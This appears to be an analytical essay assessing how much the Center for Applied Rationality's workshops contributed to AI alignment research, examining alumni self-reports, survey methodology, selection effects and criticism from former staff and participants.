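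Garrabrant's half-year could matter more than any of these fractions. He was mainly responsible for logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, which Soares considered MIRI's most important result in five years. MIRI traces it to work that Garrabrant led in late 2015, around the time he joined. Opinions of MIRI's research differed, though. MIRI described Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviews of its work as "generally quite critical". *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) describes a much larger grant the next year, by which time the foundation had received a very positive review of logical induction from a respected machine learning researcher. How much someone values 5 to 10% of MIRI's output will therefore depend on their opinion of its research.

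### How well people judge what would have happened

In randomised trials, researchers can compare what participants believe a programme did for them with what it actually did. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2005) used a trial of a large American job-training programme that randomly assigned 20,601 people either to a group that could take part or to a control group. Well over half of the participants later told interviewers that the programme had helped them get a job or do better at one. Comparison with the control group suggested that it had improved employment for at most a few percent. This estimate assumes that the programme did not change people's ranking, so that those who would have done best without it also did best with it.

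The answers also didn't show who had benefited. Young men had the worst results of four demographic groups on all eight measures of employment and earnings, but they were the second most likely to say the programme had helped. More than half of the participants who had earned nothing in the 18 months since assignment also said it had helped. Some may have been thinking of benefits the trial didn't measure, or of jobs they still expected to get.

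As far as Smith and colleagues could tell, participants judged by how much help they had received, how well they were doing, and how much their situation had improved, all of which were easier to see than what would have happened without the help. By those standards, a MIRI researcher would credit CFAR even if it had made no difference. The training was long and intense, the researcher now had a job they wanted, and a lot had changed since the workshop.

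Other programmes have the same problem. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared participants' judgments with experimental results in three employment programmes. They found essentially no relationship in two and a modest one in the third, which they suspect was due to the question's wording.

CFAR's approach was better than a yes-or-no question because it had people think about what they would have done otherwise, but their answers may still be wrong. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants in a business-plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. He asked winners for the percent chance that they would be running a firm if they had lost, which is close to what LaVictoire estimated. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped them stay in business and grow. If LaVictoire made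 the same mistake, his 30% estimate was too low.

Jakiela and coauthors, however, found that participants in programmes for unemployed young people in Africa had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about the effects on their choice of occupation. That is plausible, because people often know which job they were about to take. It is much harder to know how many theorems you would otherwise have proved. Taylor's report that she had planned to work at Google therefore deserves more trust than her estimate that she became 15 to 20% more productive.

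Soares's figure has a similar weakness. Each year MIRI predicted its progress in each research area on a scale from 1 to 5, then graded the result. For 2017 it predicted a 1 for robust delegation, the problem of handing a task to a more capable system, and later gave itself a 4. A gain of 5 to 10% would be too small to detect alongside surprises of that size. Soares knew the researchers well, so his estimate is an informed impression, but he had no way to measure the gain.

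Most of the researchers also had other routes into the field. Fallenstein was collaborating with MIRI, Garrabrant was working on its problems, LaVictoire knew people around it, and Taylor and Benson-Tilsen already cared about AI safety. Even if they remember a conversation at CFAR that changed their mind, they can't know whether another conversation would have done the same.

### Who spoke and who did not

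Many of the people who praised CFAR were close to it. According to *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), Andrew Critch, a CFAR co-founder, joined MIRI's research team that September. So when Soares estimated what the team owed to CFAR, he was partly judging the work of a CFAR co-founder. Tegmark, who called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the Future of Life Institute, had attended a CFAR workshop, and his institute had funded CFAR.

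Still, the researchers don't seem to have been trying to flatter CFAR. Taylor thought she would probably have joined MIRI anyway, and LaVictoire questioned his own numbers. Alexei Andreev, a co-founder of Arbital, said that each step of his career could have happened without CFAR, though perhaps later. Ben Hoffman, who wrote about AI risk and effective altruism, credited CFAR directly with about 20% of the changes in thinking that led to his work and the wider rationality community with another 40%, though he found the two hard to separate. Taylor went on to publish a critical account of MIRI and CFAR in 2021.

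CFAR profiled four of MIRI's six research fellows, leaving out Critch and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, so it didn't pick only the most grateful people there either. The more serious gap is that the case studies miss people who attended CFAR and never reached an organisation like MIRI. If the workshops moved ten people towards alignment research and ten away from it, anyone who looked for alumni at alignment organisations would find the first ten and conclude that the workshops were a success. The same gap affects claims about research quality, because someone who spent months on self-examination and got less done would be unlikely to appear in case studies about impact.

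### What a specific story adds

The researchers' stories are easier to check than workshop ratings, which nobody else can verify. MIRI's announcements confirm that Fallenstein started in March 2014, LaVictoire in March 2015 and Taylor in August 2015, all after the workshops they described. The announcements also show that MIRI had agreed to hire Garrabrant by the end of August 2015, within weeks of the summer programme.

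Dates alone can't show what caused a decision, but some accounts include a plan made before the training. Garrabrant expected to need another year for his doctorate and took five months, seven months less than he expected, which fits his guess of half a year. Fallenstein's case is stronger evidence for a technique. MIRI was already interested in her and she already knew its work, so an introduction can't explain the change. She used goal factoring to identify a specific obstacle, then made a plan to leave. Her account would be even more convincing if she had written down her reasons for staying before the workshop.

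At least one similar account is not among those CFAR selected. In *Swimming Upstream*, Alex Turner, then a second-year doctoral student, describes attending a CFAR workshop and later sharing a taxi with Anna Salamon. When Turner mentioned preparing for technical work in AI safety, Salamon asked, "Why are you working on molecules, then?" A week later, Turner used goal factoring and internal double crux on the question, then asked CFAR staff and the alumni mailing list for advice. Turner changed adviser and moved to AI safety despite the risk of losing funding. Turner wrote this within months of the events, which left less time for memories of them to become distorted. However, Turner had already developed a research idea for an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and credited nearly every change to deliberate use of Yudkowsky's essays.

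The more likely we would be to hear such stories if the techniques did nothing, the less they should change anyone's mind. If CFAR had only brought promising people together with MIRI, there would still be plenty of stories about introductions and encouragement, like most of Garrabrant's and Krakovna's, but fewer like Fallenstein's or Taylor's account of using Focusing on a research question. When a LessWrong user called Unnamed (2017) posted a link to the case studies, the only reply came from a reader who was "updating very slightly" towards thinking that CFAR had a large impact. A very slight update seems about right for the claim that CFAR improved research. The stories are better evidence that CFAR sometimes helped people already interested in alignment decide to work on it sooner.

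## What critics and former insiders reported

Anna Salamon, who was often in charge of CFAR between 2012 and 2020 and is now its executive director, has published some of the most detailed criticism of it. In late December 2025, CFAR (2025) released a series of posts on what it had changed its mind about. In the main post, Salamon wrote that she could not run the old workshops because she could no longer stomach parts of them, though she might cheer for someone else who ran them.

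### Who counted as a promising guest

Salamon remembers being scared about AI risk all the time. At workshops she tried to put her fear aside and take an interest in the people in front of her, but she was also there to make progress on AI risk. She thought the guests most worth her attention were those who might do good work on AI safety and those likely to donate, organise alumni or spread CFAR's culture. Promise in AI safety meant skill in mathematics or computing plus "thinking in MIRI-ish ways". She says she was too tired to care much about guests whose research habits were unlike anything the staff knew.

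That habit hurt an organisation that wanted to teach research skill. A chemist with an unfamiliar way of checking results might have taught the instructors more than another programmer who already agreed with them.

Salamon says that other staff judged guests in much the same way, and that the leaders' preferences narrowed the whole alumni community. By contrast, she thinks the people who commented on the blog Overcoming Bias and met in person between 2007 and 2011 were deeply engaged without becoming a school of thought. She also thinks CFAR's instructors presented themselves as having more authority than they had earned, and that many guests arrived wanting somebody to make them more rational.

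CFAR's income encouraged all this, because its donors mostly wanted recruits for MIRI or other help with AI risk. Salamon adds in CFAR's retrospective that a good part of the workshop revenue came from effective altruists, who minded the price less because they had heard a workshop would somehow make them better at doing good. CFAR could therefore satisfy many of its donors by finding recruits, even if its classes made nobody a better researcher.

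Salamon's account is more believable because people rarely invent faults in their own work. But she was also asking for money, with a basic target of $125,000, and describing the old CFAR as flawed makes the new one look better. Other staff partly support her account. Leah, the former instructor, contrasted the new CFAR's exploratory spirit with an approach that uses workshops to turn thoughtful, driven people into possible AI risk researchers. Salamon also reported that in November 2025 Jack Carroll, an instructor, liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. Carroll replied that "at war" was an exaggeration, but recalled feeling like "an avatar of the entity CFAR" at earlier workshops and hiding as much as possible outside class.

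Salamon says that whenever someone argued in public that CFAR should do something differently, she used to feel she had to change course, refute them, or arrange things so that such people wouldn't speak up next time, for example by withholding information. From 2014 to 2020, she would "freak out" at any serious public doubt about CFAR because she believed that even a few vocal critics would destroy staff morale. CFAR published its case studies of grateful alumni during those years. They may still be accurate, but the lack of equally detailed complaints from the same period is only weak evidence that people had none.

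Salamon says that the new CFAR doesn't aim to recruit people to AI safety or to persuade anyone about AI policy. She says her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety". She no longer wants staff or guests to make large personal sacrifices because the work might help with AI risk in the long run. Many staff at the old CFAR worked more than 60 hours a week for that reason, and she fears that work done this way can be harmful on average without teaching anyone much.

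In a footnote to CFAR's September 2025 announcement, she explained more briefly that too much of her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had gone into getting many people to adopt a common account of things. She had come to believe that such efforts were useless in predictable ways. She referred readers to two earlier attempts to explain this, including her post on why CFAR didn't get farther, but was satisfied with neither. She called the curriculum "fairly cool" but said it "didn't feedback its way to superpowers".

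### Taylor's account and the replies

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, told CFAR for its case studies that it had made her more productive. Her later account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, was much more critical. She published it in 2021, after a former member of Leverage, another organisation with ties to the rationality community, wrote about her time there. Taylor said she had posted little about her own experience until then, largely because she was afraid.

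Taylor wrote that by 2017 she considered CFAR "pretty corrupt", and that she tried to form a separate group when her attempts to communicate with CFAR failed. In the discussion that followed, she called herself a "dissident" of that period and acknowledged that the old conflict still affected her relations with people there. She had noticed people justifying what they did by saying it helped MIRI. She also thought MIRI had published far less good work since 2017, and she doubted that its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She acknowledged that disillusionment might have led her to overestimate the change.

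Much of the argument was about what caused the mental health problems Taylor had described. Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, summarises a comment by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who attributed the problems to the influence of a former head of MIRI and said she had left this out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others called the omission serious enough to be misleading. Taylor's post had a score above 200 on LessWrong before Alexander's comment, but it had fallen to 61 by the time she wrote the follow-up, when his comment stood at 382.

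The votes show whom readers found more convincing, which is weak evidence about the cause of an illness. The dispute also has little bearing on alignment research, because MIRI's research could have got worse after 2017 even if Alexander is entirely right about Taylor's health.

Her former employer at MIRI replied that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, and praised two of her research contributions. Another commenter made broader charges, including that staff felt alienated from the rest of society and looked down on outsiders. Former CFAR staff disputed these. One said the description matched their experience "zero percent" and that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there. Another called several of the charges "flatly false", but granted that many contained some truth. These replies are a reason not to treat the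 commenter's experience as typical, but they can't show that it was invented, because colleagues can have very different experiences of the same office.

Salamon said she was relieved that Taylor had made room for the conversation, and did not think Taylor was saying that CFAR was unusually bad. When a reader guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, Salamon answered that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was.

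Taylor's two accounts are compatible, since Focusing may have helped her get unstuck in her work while she came to believe the organisation was heading the wrong way. If both are accurate, they support the claim that CFAR made people more capable but weaken the claim that it improved their direction.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also credited CFAR in the case studies, gave a similarly mixed verdict when he commented on the announcement of the new workshops. He said that earlier CFAR activities had often been very helpful to many people, including him, but also "not infrequently damaging to epistemics" (to how people form beliefs) for reasons to do with groups. He thought CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, had done far too little to treat newcomers as "authors of the group narrative", and that repeated patches had failed to fix the underlying problem. At least two of the six technical researchers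 whom CFAR profiled in 2017 have thus later said that something was wrong with how people around it thought together.

### Sabien's objection to resuming workshops

Duncan Sabien worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, was its longtime curriculum director and wrote its handbook. When CFAR announced that it would run workshops again, he commented that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He had not dealt with the organisation since he left, and he made no confident predictions about the new workshops. He objected to some of the people running them. He had written to one of them in June 2022 saying that they should leave any such project to others, and got no reply.

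Sabien said he had directly observed that certain staff had their own agendas, often unstated, which could put a participant's interests second, third or lower. AI was only one of these agendas. He considered this dangerous because participants spend days in an isolated place rethinking their goals and habits, among instructors with clearly higher status. He believed more than 95% of participants had no such problem, and that the exceptions were people staff thought they could make some use of.

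Salamon disagreed with this description of her and her colleagues. She said that she felt a duty of care and generally told people when she had a particular agenda for them, such as recruiting them to AI safety. She now admits mistakes in how CFAR shaped a community, but denies failing in her obligations to individuals. Another commenter observed that people who disclose a conflict of interest usually remain just as biased, though others trust them more.

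Sabien gave no examples. A commenter complained that nobody can answer such a general charge, and that people would gossip about it for years without learning anything. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could, given constraints he would rather not have. He invited readers to weigh the warning by how much they trusted his judgment, which doesn't help readers who know nothing about him.

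He did make one good point about the replies, which is that if a practice harms only a few people, most alumni will have seen nothing wrong and will sincerely say so. Five per cent of CFAR's roughly 1,900 guests is 95 people, too few to change an average satisfaction score much. But if Salamon is right about which guests interested the staff most, those 95 could include many of the people who went on to work on alignment. A survey of all alumni could then be very favourable and still miss what happened to the future alignment researchers.

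Other critics doubted that the classes were anything special, though they had no complaint about the staff's motives. An alumnus of a free 2022 workshop in Prague liked the event and welcomed CFAR's return, but found the techniques not very different from those of a time-management course combined with group coaching. The alumnus suspected that part of the effect came from the atmosphere of commitment and people's expectations of themselves. A second commenter thought that the main benefit was networking, and that people who had become much more rational had done so by spending about ten times as long on it.

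### How a programme can produce agreement

The AIRCS workshops for programmers were openly a recruitment programme. A former staff member who defends them describes them as part of an extended job interview. Staff and participants assessed each other, and to some extent the staff also taught the culture of MIRI and the rationality community. About a quarter of the content was Circling, a practice in which people sit in a group and talk about what they are feeling and noticing in one another.

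The staff member recalls spending days in deep personal conversation with people and then deciding fairly quickly, in a meeting, not to select them. Staff discussed this tension, and the staff member knows of no one whom staff exploited or treated badly. Most participants had a good experience, and those who didn't mostly felt they had wasted their time.

Even if everyone behaved well, participants who wanted a job at MIRI had a reason to sound like people who already worked there. Some would have been pretending, but others would have come to think that way. After four days of explaining a research problem in MIRI's terms to people who respond warmly when the explanation goes well, a person may find those terms natural.

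A group can also come to agree without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between two approaches to alignment. If staff invite back 40 of the 50 who share their approach and 10 of the 50 who don't, 80% of the returning group will favour the staff's approach. Newcomers will then find that most of the able people they talk to favour this approach, and may reasonably take that as evidence for it.

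Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Suppose ten researchers choose between two approaches that seemed equally good beforehand, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. If they choose independently and eight pick the first, the odds that it is better are (0.6/0.4)^(8−2), or about 11 to 1. If all ten instead adopt the opinion of one teacher, who also has a 60% chance of being right, the odds are only 3 to 2. A programme that rewards agreement can therefore make its graduates more confident even though their agreement has become weaker evidence that they are right.

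Outside feedback could correct this, but much of MIRI's research became private during the years when CFAR was mostly a hiring ground for it. Outsiders who thought the recruits were working on the wrong problems often couldn't read the work and say why. The recruits may have chosen the right problems, but few people could check. A commenter on the 2025 announcement said the rationality community had set out to be faster than science and often failed to meet the standards of a reasonably healthy scientific subfield.

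### The case against this reading

Good teaching also makes people agree, as when students give more similar answers after a probability course because more of their answers are right. If MIRI's arguments were sound, a workshop that explained them clearly would move people towards MIRI's view, but so would a workshop that merely rewarded agreement. Participants in the two workshops would respond differently to new evidence against the view, but nobody seems to have recorded those responses.

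CFAR's events may also have been less uniform than Salamon remembers. One regular complained that at least a quarter of attendees in recent years probably hadn't read Yudkowsky's essays and didn't share the way of thinking they teach. The regular wasn't sure that all the staff had read them either, and wanted more common ground because people who reason differently struggle to discuss questions they can't easily test. Alignment research in those years involved many such questions, so a shared outlook had practical value even if it carried a risk.

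Not all alumni ended up agreeing with MIRI. Taylor tried to start a rival group, and Victoria Krakovna went to work at DeepMind. A former staff member who had also been a participant and volunteer mentor wrote that CFAR had made them "more openly disagreeable" and taught them to value their own voice. Still, Taylor says she was afraid to write about her experience for years, which is what one would expect if the community punished dissent.

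Salamon reports that a sizable majority of those she heard from were enthusiastic about the workshops' return. Two former instructors, Renshin and Adam Scholl, said so publicly, but several old friends and colleagues quietly doubted that it was a good idea. People who still follow CFAR's announcements probably like it more than those who drifted away. Someone could also want a place to send their friends and still think that CFAR did little for research.

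In the one favourable report about a research problem, Salamon says that the programmer Edward Kmett got a small breakthrough on something he had been stuck on when he tried Focusing in a class designed for researchers. She mentions it in passing and doesn't describe the problem. Her report resembles Taylor's account of using Focusing at MIRI, and neither story depends on agreeing with anyone about alignment.

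Salamon suspects that the old workshops were good for people on balance, particularly those who "passed through briefly" and kept other influences in their lives. If she is right, a physicist who went home after four days was less likely to absorb a single outlook than someone who came back, moved to the Bay Area and took a job at MIRI or CFAR. CFAR could also most easily count the careers of this second group as successes.

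CFAR alumni might have faced other pressures to conform elsewhere. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their researchers could publish from about 2022, as they turned to commercial products, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A researcher who skipped CFAR and joined a company would not necessarily have been freer to follow an unpopular idea, so a fair assessment would compare CFAR's influence with that of the employers and mentors its alumni would otherwise have had.

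CFAR's influence led at least one alumnus away from safety research. In a comment on the 2025 announcement, they said a workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). They had enjoyed the workshop but now thought this result was bad, and weren't sure they had come close to undoing the harm. They worried that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the capabilities researchers who are least concerned about catastrophe. They couldn't see how to prevent this, since CFAR had already been trying to get people to think about consequences.

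## What CFAR's alumni survey found, and who was in it

CFAR sent its survey to all its alumni, whereas it chose the subjects of its January 2017 case studies because it already knew their work was relevant. In May 2016, it asked alumni whether contact with CFAR had led them to do more good in the world. It asked those who said yes to describe what had changed and what part CFAR had played. In June 2017, it sent a revised version with more prompts for written answers.

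Staff read the answers and judged whether each person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old path, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. CFAR counted anyone who met all three criteria as having an "increase in expected impact", or IEI. The impact did not need to have happened yet, as long as the person was taking concrete steps towards it.

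The test was clearest for donors. To count, they had to give at least $5,000 to effective charities or plan to give 5% of their income, and staff applied the $5,000 minimum to each criterion. Suppose a programmer gave $2,000 before the workshop and $10,000 after it. Both the total and the increase are large enough. But if a pay rise would have brought the programmer's donations to $7,000 anyway, CFAR is responsible for only $3,000, so the programmer doesn't count.

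For research, staff had no such threshold, so they judged the written answers themselves. They knew some of the respondents and had reason to hope that the workshops had worked. CFAR did not report how often two staff members would have coded the same answers the same way.

The criteria were also better at identifying people who entered the field than researchers who improved within it. A chemistry student who leaves for AI safety has clearly changed paths, but an alignment researcher who starts working 20% faster on the same problem might not count, even if the extra work is worth more than the student's.

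### What the 159 were doing

CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017 and identified 159 of them, or 18%, as having an IEI. It sorted them by their main type of work.

| Main type of work | Alumni | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 32 | Donors to effective altruist organisations or causes |
| Technical AI safety career path | 28 | People taking concrete steps towards the field, without a job or track record in it |
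| Effective altruism career path | 27 | People doing or preparing for other altruistic work, mostly outside effective altruist organisations |
| Effective altruist and AI organisations | 19 | People who had worked with organisations such as Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, DeepMind or OpenAI |
| Group leaders | 17 | Organisers of local groups and events |
| MIRI | 15 | People who had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it |
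| CFAR and its youth camps | 13 | People who had worked with CFAR or the summer camps SPARC and ESPR |
| Other | 8 | People contributing in other ways |

None of these categories measures the quality of anyone's research. The MIRI category comes closest, since MIRI had presumably judged these people's abilities before working with them, but it doesn't separate researchers from other staff. The category for other organisations includes both DeepMind and GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The two categories add up to 34 people, less than 4% of alumni, and it's unlikely that all of them did alignment research.

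The count of 28 people preparing for technical AI safety careers is harder to interpret. Some may have become excellent researchers, and others may have spent six months on a reading list and gone back to their old jobs. In June 2017, each of them would have counted as one IEI.

The count is partly circular because it includes 13 people who worked with CFAR or the camps. Working for CFAR is a high-impact path only if CFAR's programmes do a lot of good, which the survey was supposed to help establish. CFAR left out anyone who had worked there before attending a programme, but it included participants it later hired. Without these 13 people, the count falls to 146, or 16% of alumni.

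A count also gives someone who founds and runs a nonprofit the same weight as someone who gives it $5,000. CFAR tried to correct for this by rating each IEI from 0.1 to 10, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours does. Staff gave the highest average ratings to people at MIRI and the other organisations, and the lowest to donors and those in the "other" category. But CFAR found the ratings less useful than it had hoped, because impact seemed to vary by a factor of more than 100, and staff could not tell whether someone at the top deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200. If the other 158 people averaged 1, rating that one person 200 instead of 10 would more than double the total, from 168 to 358.

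### Missing answers and unreliable memories

By CFAR's own criteria, the count of 159 is probably too low. Roughly half of the alumni never filled in the survey, and staff recorded about a quarter of those who did as having no IEI because they had written too little for anyone to tell. If exactly half answered, about 36% of them had an IEI, and the same rate among the rest would bring the total to around 318. The real rate among non-respondents was probably lower, since people whose lives had changed had more reason to reply. Staff were also unlikely to miss a career change at MIRI, since they added a few alumni to the count after talking to them.

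Even if all the alumni had answered, the results would still have depended on what they believed about CFAR's role, which the survey asked them directly. The job-training trial is a reason to distrust such answers.

People can also misremember where they started. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which Conway and Ross (1984) randomly assigned some people to training in study methods that didn't work. Those who took the training studied no better afterwards than those who hadn't, but they reported that they had improved, because they remembered their earlier ability as lower than they had rated it at the time.

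An alumnus who now works on AI safety might likewise remember their old career plans as aimless, though they had already been reading about the subject and thinking of changing fields. Staff would then wrongly conclude that the new path was a substantial improvement and that CFAR had caused it. CFAR interviewed every applicant for admission, so it could have guarded against this by recording each person's plans then and comparing them with what the person did later.

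### The 22 interviews

In July 2017, CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It focused on people whose work related to existential risk and whose success CFAR might plausibly have influenced, and it left out those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two people didn't reply or didn't want a profile. Staff dropped another five after finding that CFAR hadn't affected their paths much, which left 22.

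Staff had thought it plausible that CFAR mattered to all 27 people they could assess, but they changed their minds about those five. The interviews could therefore produce an answer that CFAR didn't want. Staff who coded the survey often had less information, and may have credited CFAR with other careers that an interview would have ruled out.

Most of each interview was about what the person would be doing if they had never come across CFAR. CFAR thought this question would draw less flattery than asking whether CFAR had made a difference to their lives. The agreeable answer to the direct question is yes, while the agreeable answer to the counterfactual one is that they would have done something valuable anyway, which gives CFAR less credit. Interviewers also asked about other influences, so that people would consider the rest of their lives too.

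This was a sensible approach, and some evidence supports it. Smith and colleagues found that participants' judgments had some relationship to the real effects in only one of three employment programmes. Participants in that programme said whether they agreed that "I went to work sooner than I would have", while those in the other two said only whether the programme had helped or prepared them. But the programmes also differed in other ways, and three is a small number to generalise from.

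Smith and colleagues suggest going further, for example by asking participants for the percent chance that they would have a job today if they had not taken part. They also suggest asking participants to imagine 100 similar people whose programme was cancelled after it accepted them, and to estimate how many now have jobs. CFAR could have asked its alumni how many of 100 such people would now be doing alignment research. That question might be easier to answer honestly, because alumni could give a low number without implying that they would have failed on their own.

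Better wording can make respondents less polite, but they still won't know what would have happened without the programme. Some will give it too much credit, as McKenzie's prize-winners did, and a confident person may be too sure that they would have succeeded without help. Only the interviews used the counterfactual framing throughout, and most of the 159 came from the survey, which asked the more flattering question.

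CFAR turned each interview into a profile of about two pages and sent it to the person to check. Staff then read all the profiles and considered, among other things, how replaceable each person was, how large a donation their employer would accept in their place, and what percentage of the credit CFAR deserved. They concluded that for 13 of the 22 people, the increase in expected impact was worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organisation. Nobody outside CFAR could check this, because the profiles were too personal to publish.

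Staff chose ten of the 22 mainly for what they had done or were doing, and the other 12 mainly for what they were expected to do. CFAR admitted that it was especially likely to overestimate future impact. By the time it published its results, two of the 12 had taken new jobs or achieved something new, so at least some of the forecasts were starting to come true. CFAR also thought it might underestimate people whose worldview differed from its own. For example, staff might have considered an alumnus a failure because they thought his or her approach to alignment was hopeless, even if other people considered that alumnus a success.

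Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety, nine of them on technical problems. All 12 knew about AI safety before they came to CFAR, so CFAR didn't introduce any of them to it. For eight it was already a major focus, and some of those eight had done research with MIRI. CFAR may still have persuaded the other four to take AI safety up seriously, or helped the eight start sooner or work better.

Interviewees gave several reasons for thinking CFAR had helped. Some had thought more strategically about their careers and become willing to consider unusual options, such as graduating early. Some found a job in effective altruism through people they met at CFAR. Others could think about existential risk without feeling overwhelmed, or could think about how AI was likely to develop separately from the social pressures around discussing it. A few reasons concern the quality of a person's work more directly.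 People said a technique they used regularly had helped them choose which tasks to do first, understand computer programs more deeply, or be more useful when colleagues asked for help. CFAR did not say how many people gave each reason, or whether those who described better work were alignment researchers.

CFAR said its own role was easier to estimate when people had changed careers than when they had become more effective or learned a skill. The 2016 workshop, CFAR for Machine Learning researchers, was meant mainly to get researchers to think more carefully about the effects of AI. A year later, CFAR still found it difficult to say how well the workshop had done this.

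### Who was likely to have an IEI

CFAR surveyed only its own alumni, so it could compare them with one another but not with people who had not attended. The differences it found among alumni show how much the results depended on who attended.

Among people who, as far as CFAR knew, had been involved in effective altruism or the rationality community before they attended, 32% had an IEI, compared with 14% of the others. So before classes began, CFAR could have identified a group that was more than twice as likely to be counted as having an IEI.

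If the two percentages cover all 894 alumni, about 190 had been involved in the community beforehand, and they account for about 60 of the 159 IEIs. The other 99 or so went to people with no known connection to it, which is a point in CFAR's favour. But many of the 159 went to donors or organisers of local groups, and none of the interviewees who worked on AI safety were new to the subject.

The other strong predictors are harder to interpret because they concern what people did after they first attended. Of the alumni with an IEI, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or gone to an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of the survey respondents without one. The extra contact may have helped, but as CFAR pointed out, people who already cared a lot about the community's goals would be more likely both to come back and to change careers. Staff also heard more about the lives of people they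 saw often, and volunteering could lead to a job at CFAR, which could count as an IEI.

Moving to the San Francisco Bay Area has a similar problem. In the IEI group, 29% said they had moved there due to CFAR, compared with 7% of the others. Someone who took a job at MIRI, which is in the Bay Area, might move because their career had already changed. Saying that they moved because of CFAR also comes close to saying that CFAR played a significant role in their new path, which is one of the criteria for an IEI. The two answers would therefore be correlated even if moving didn't help anyone.

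### How useless training can look effective

A selection effect can make training look valuable even when the training does nothing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 already lean towards alignment research. Half of those 100 attend a workshop, as do a tenth of the other 900. With or without the workshop, 40% of those who lean towards alignment and 2% of the rest become alignment researchers.

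| | People | Become researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended, already leaning | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Attended, not leaning | 90 | 1.8 | 2% |
| **All who attended** | **140** | **21.8** | **15.6%** |
| Stayed away, already leaning | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Stayed away, not leaning | 810 | 16.2 | 2% |
| **All who stayed away** | **860** | **36.2** | **4.2%** |

Attendees are almost four times as likely as non-attendees to become alignment researchers, even though the workshop changed nobody's career. The difference arises because 36% of attendees already leaned towards alignment, compared with 6% of non-attendees. The organisers could sincerely point to 22 alignment researchers among their alumni, but about 20 of them would have already leaned that way when they arrived.

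If we could see who was leaning, we could compare attendees and non-attendees with the same leaning, and the difference would disappear. In practice, an evaluator has to use something easier to observe, such as whether a person had been to a local meetup. Suppose half of the leaning people and a tenth of the others had been to one, and that among people with the same leaning, those who had been to a meetup were just as likely to attend the workshop as those who hadn't. Among people who had been to a meetup, 30% of attendees and 11% of non-attendees become researchers, compared with 11% and 3% among those who hadn't. After this adjustment, the useless workshop still appears to make people about three times as likely to become researchers.

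The same arithmetic can hide a real effect. If the workshop raised the rate among the 50 attendees who leaned toward alignment research from 40% to 50%, it would create five more researchers and raise the share of all attendees who become researchers from 15.6% to 19.1%. Five more alignment researchers would have been a very good result for a small field in 2017, but anyone who saw only the 19.1% could not tell them apart from the 22 who would have become researchers anyway.

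Even a perfect record of people's earlier interests might not show how much CFAR influenced them. One interviewee said that before attending, they had benefited from people in the community who encouraged them to think more strategically. If CFAR had helped to make that kind of encouragement a habit in the community, part of what looks like a selection effect was CFAR's own influence on people before they applied.

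### AI-focused programmes and mainline workshops

Using its 0.1-to-10 ratings, CFAR found that the increase in impact per participant was roughly 3.3 times as large after AI-focused programmes as after mainline workshops. The AI-focused programmes included the Workshop on AI Safety Strategy, CFAR for Machine Learning researchers, and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program and its 2017 equivalent.

The figure of 3.3 is the average of two ratios. CFAR calculated two because many people had attended more than one programme, and it couldn't easily tell which had made the difference. The first calculation credited a person's whole rating to every programme they attended, which gave a ratio of 3.7. The second credited it only to the first programme they attended, which gave 2.9.

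A simplified example shows why the answers differ. Suppose 100 people start at mainline workshops and have an average rating of 1, while ten others start at AI-focused programmes and average 3. If we credit only the first programme each person attended, the ratio is 3. Now suppose five of the 100 later attended an AI-focused programme, and these five account for 25 of their group's 100 points. If we give every programme full credit, the mainline average stays at 1, but the AI-focused programmes now have 15 participants and 55 points, an average of about 3.7. The ratio rises because of these five people, but a mainline workshop may have helped them, and they may have chosen the later programme because they were already heading towards AI safety.

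Neither calculation allows for differences between the people who attended. CFAR and MIRI selected participants for the AI-focused programmes partly for their interest in AI safety and their technical ability. Prior involvement in the community alone separated alumni with a 32% chance of an IEI from those with a 14% chance, a ratio of 2.3. Technical ability would widen the gap, because staff gave some of the highest ratings to people at MIRI and AI organisations, and people with technical skills had the best chance of getting those jobs. Selection could therefore account for all of the 3.3, though that doesn't prove it did. CFAR could have tested this by randomly assigning some of the people who qualified for an AI-focused programme to a mainline workshop instead.

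The interviews contain somewhat better evidence for the AI-focused programmes. For four of the nine people doing technical AI safety work, one of these programmes was the most influential part of their involvement with CFAR, though only about one in nine of CFAR's programmes had that focus. All four were among the 13 people with the largest increases in expected impact. Comparing different experiences of the same person removes some of the differences between people. But somebody who already wants to work on alignment will naturally remember the weeks spent on alignment as the most influential.

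CFAR planned to use these findings when deciding which participants to look for, and that could easily have gone wrong. In the example of the useless workshop, the organisers would notice that nearly all their successes had arrived interested in alignment, and might decide to admit only such people. The share of alumni who became researchers would rise from 15.6% to 40%, but there would be no more researchers than before. If a workshop can change minds, it may do more good for undecided people, even though fewer of them will end up in the field.

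### The count in 2019

Two years later, CFAR looked at technical alignment researchers, whether or not they were alumni. In its December progress report, CFAR (2019) counted 66 of them at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some sort, and workshops seemed to have had "some non-trivial causal role" in the careers of at least 15 of the 66.

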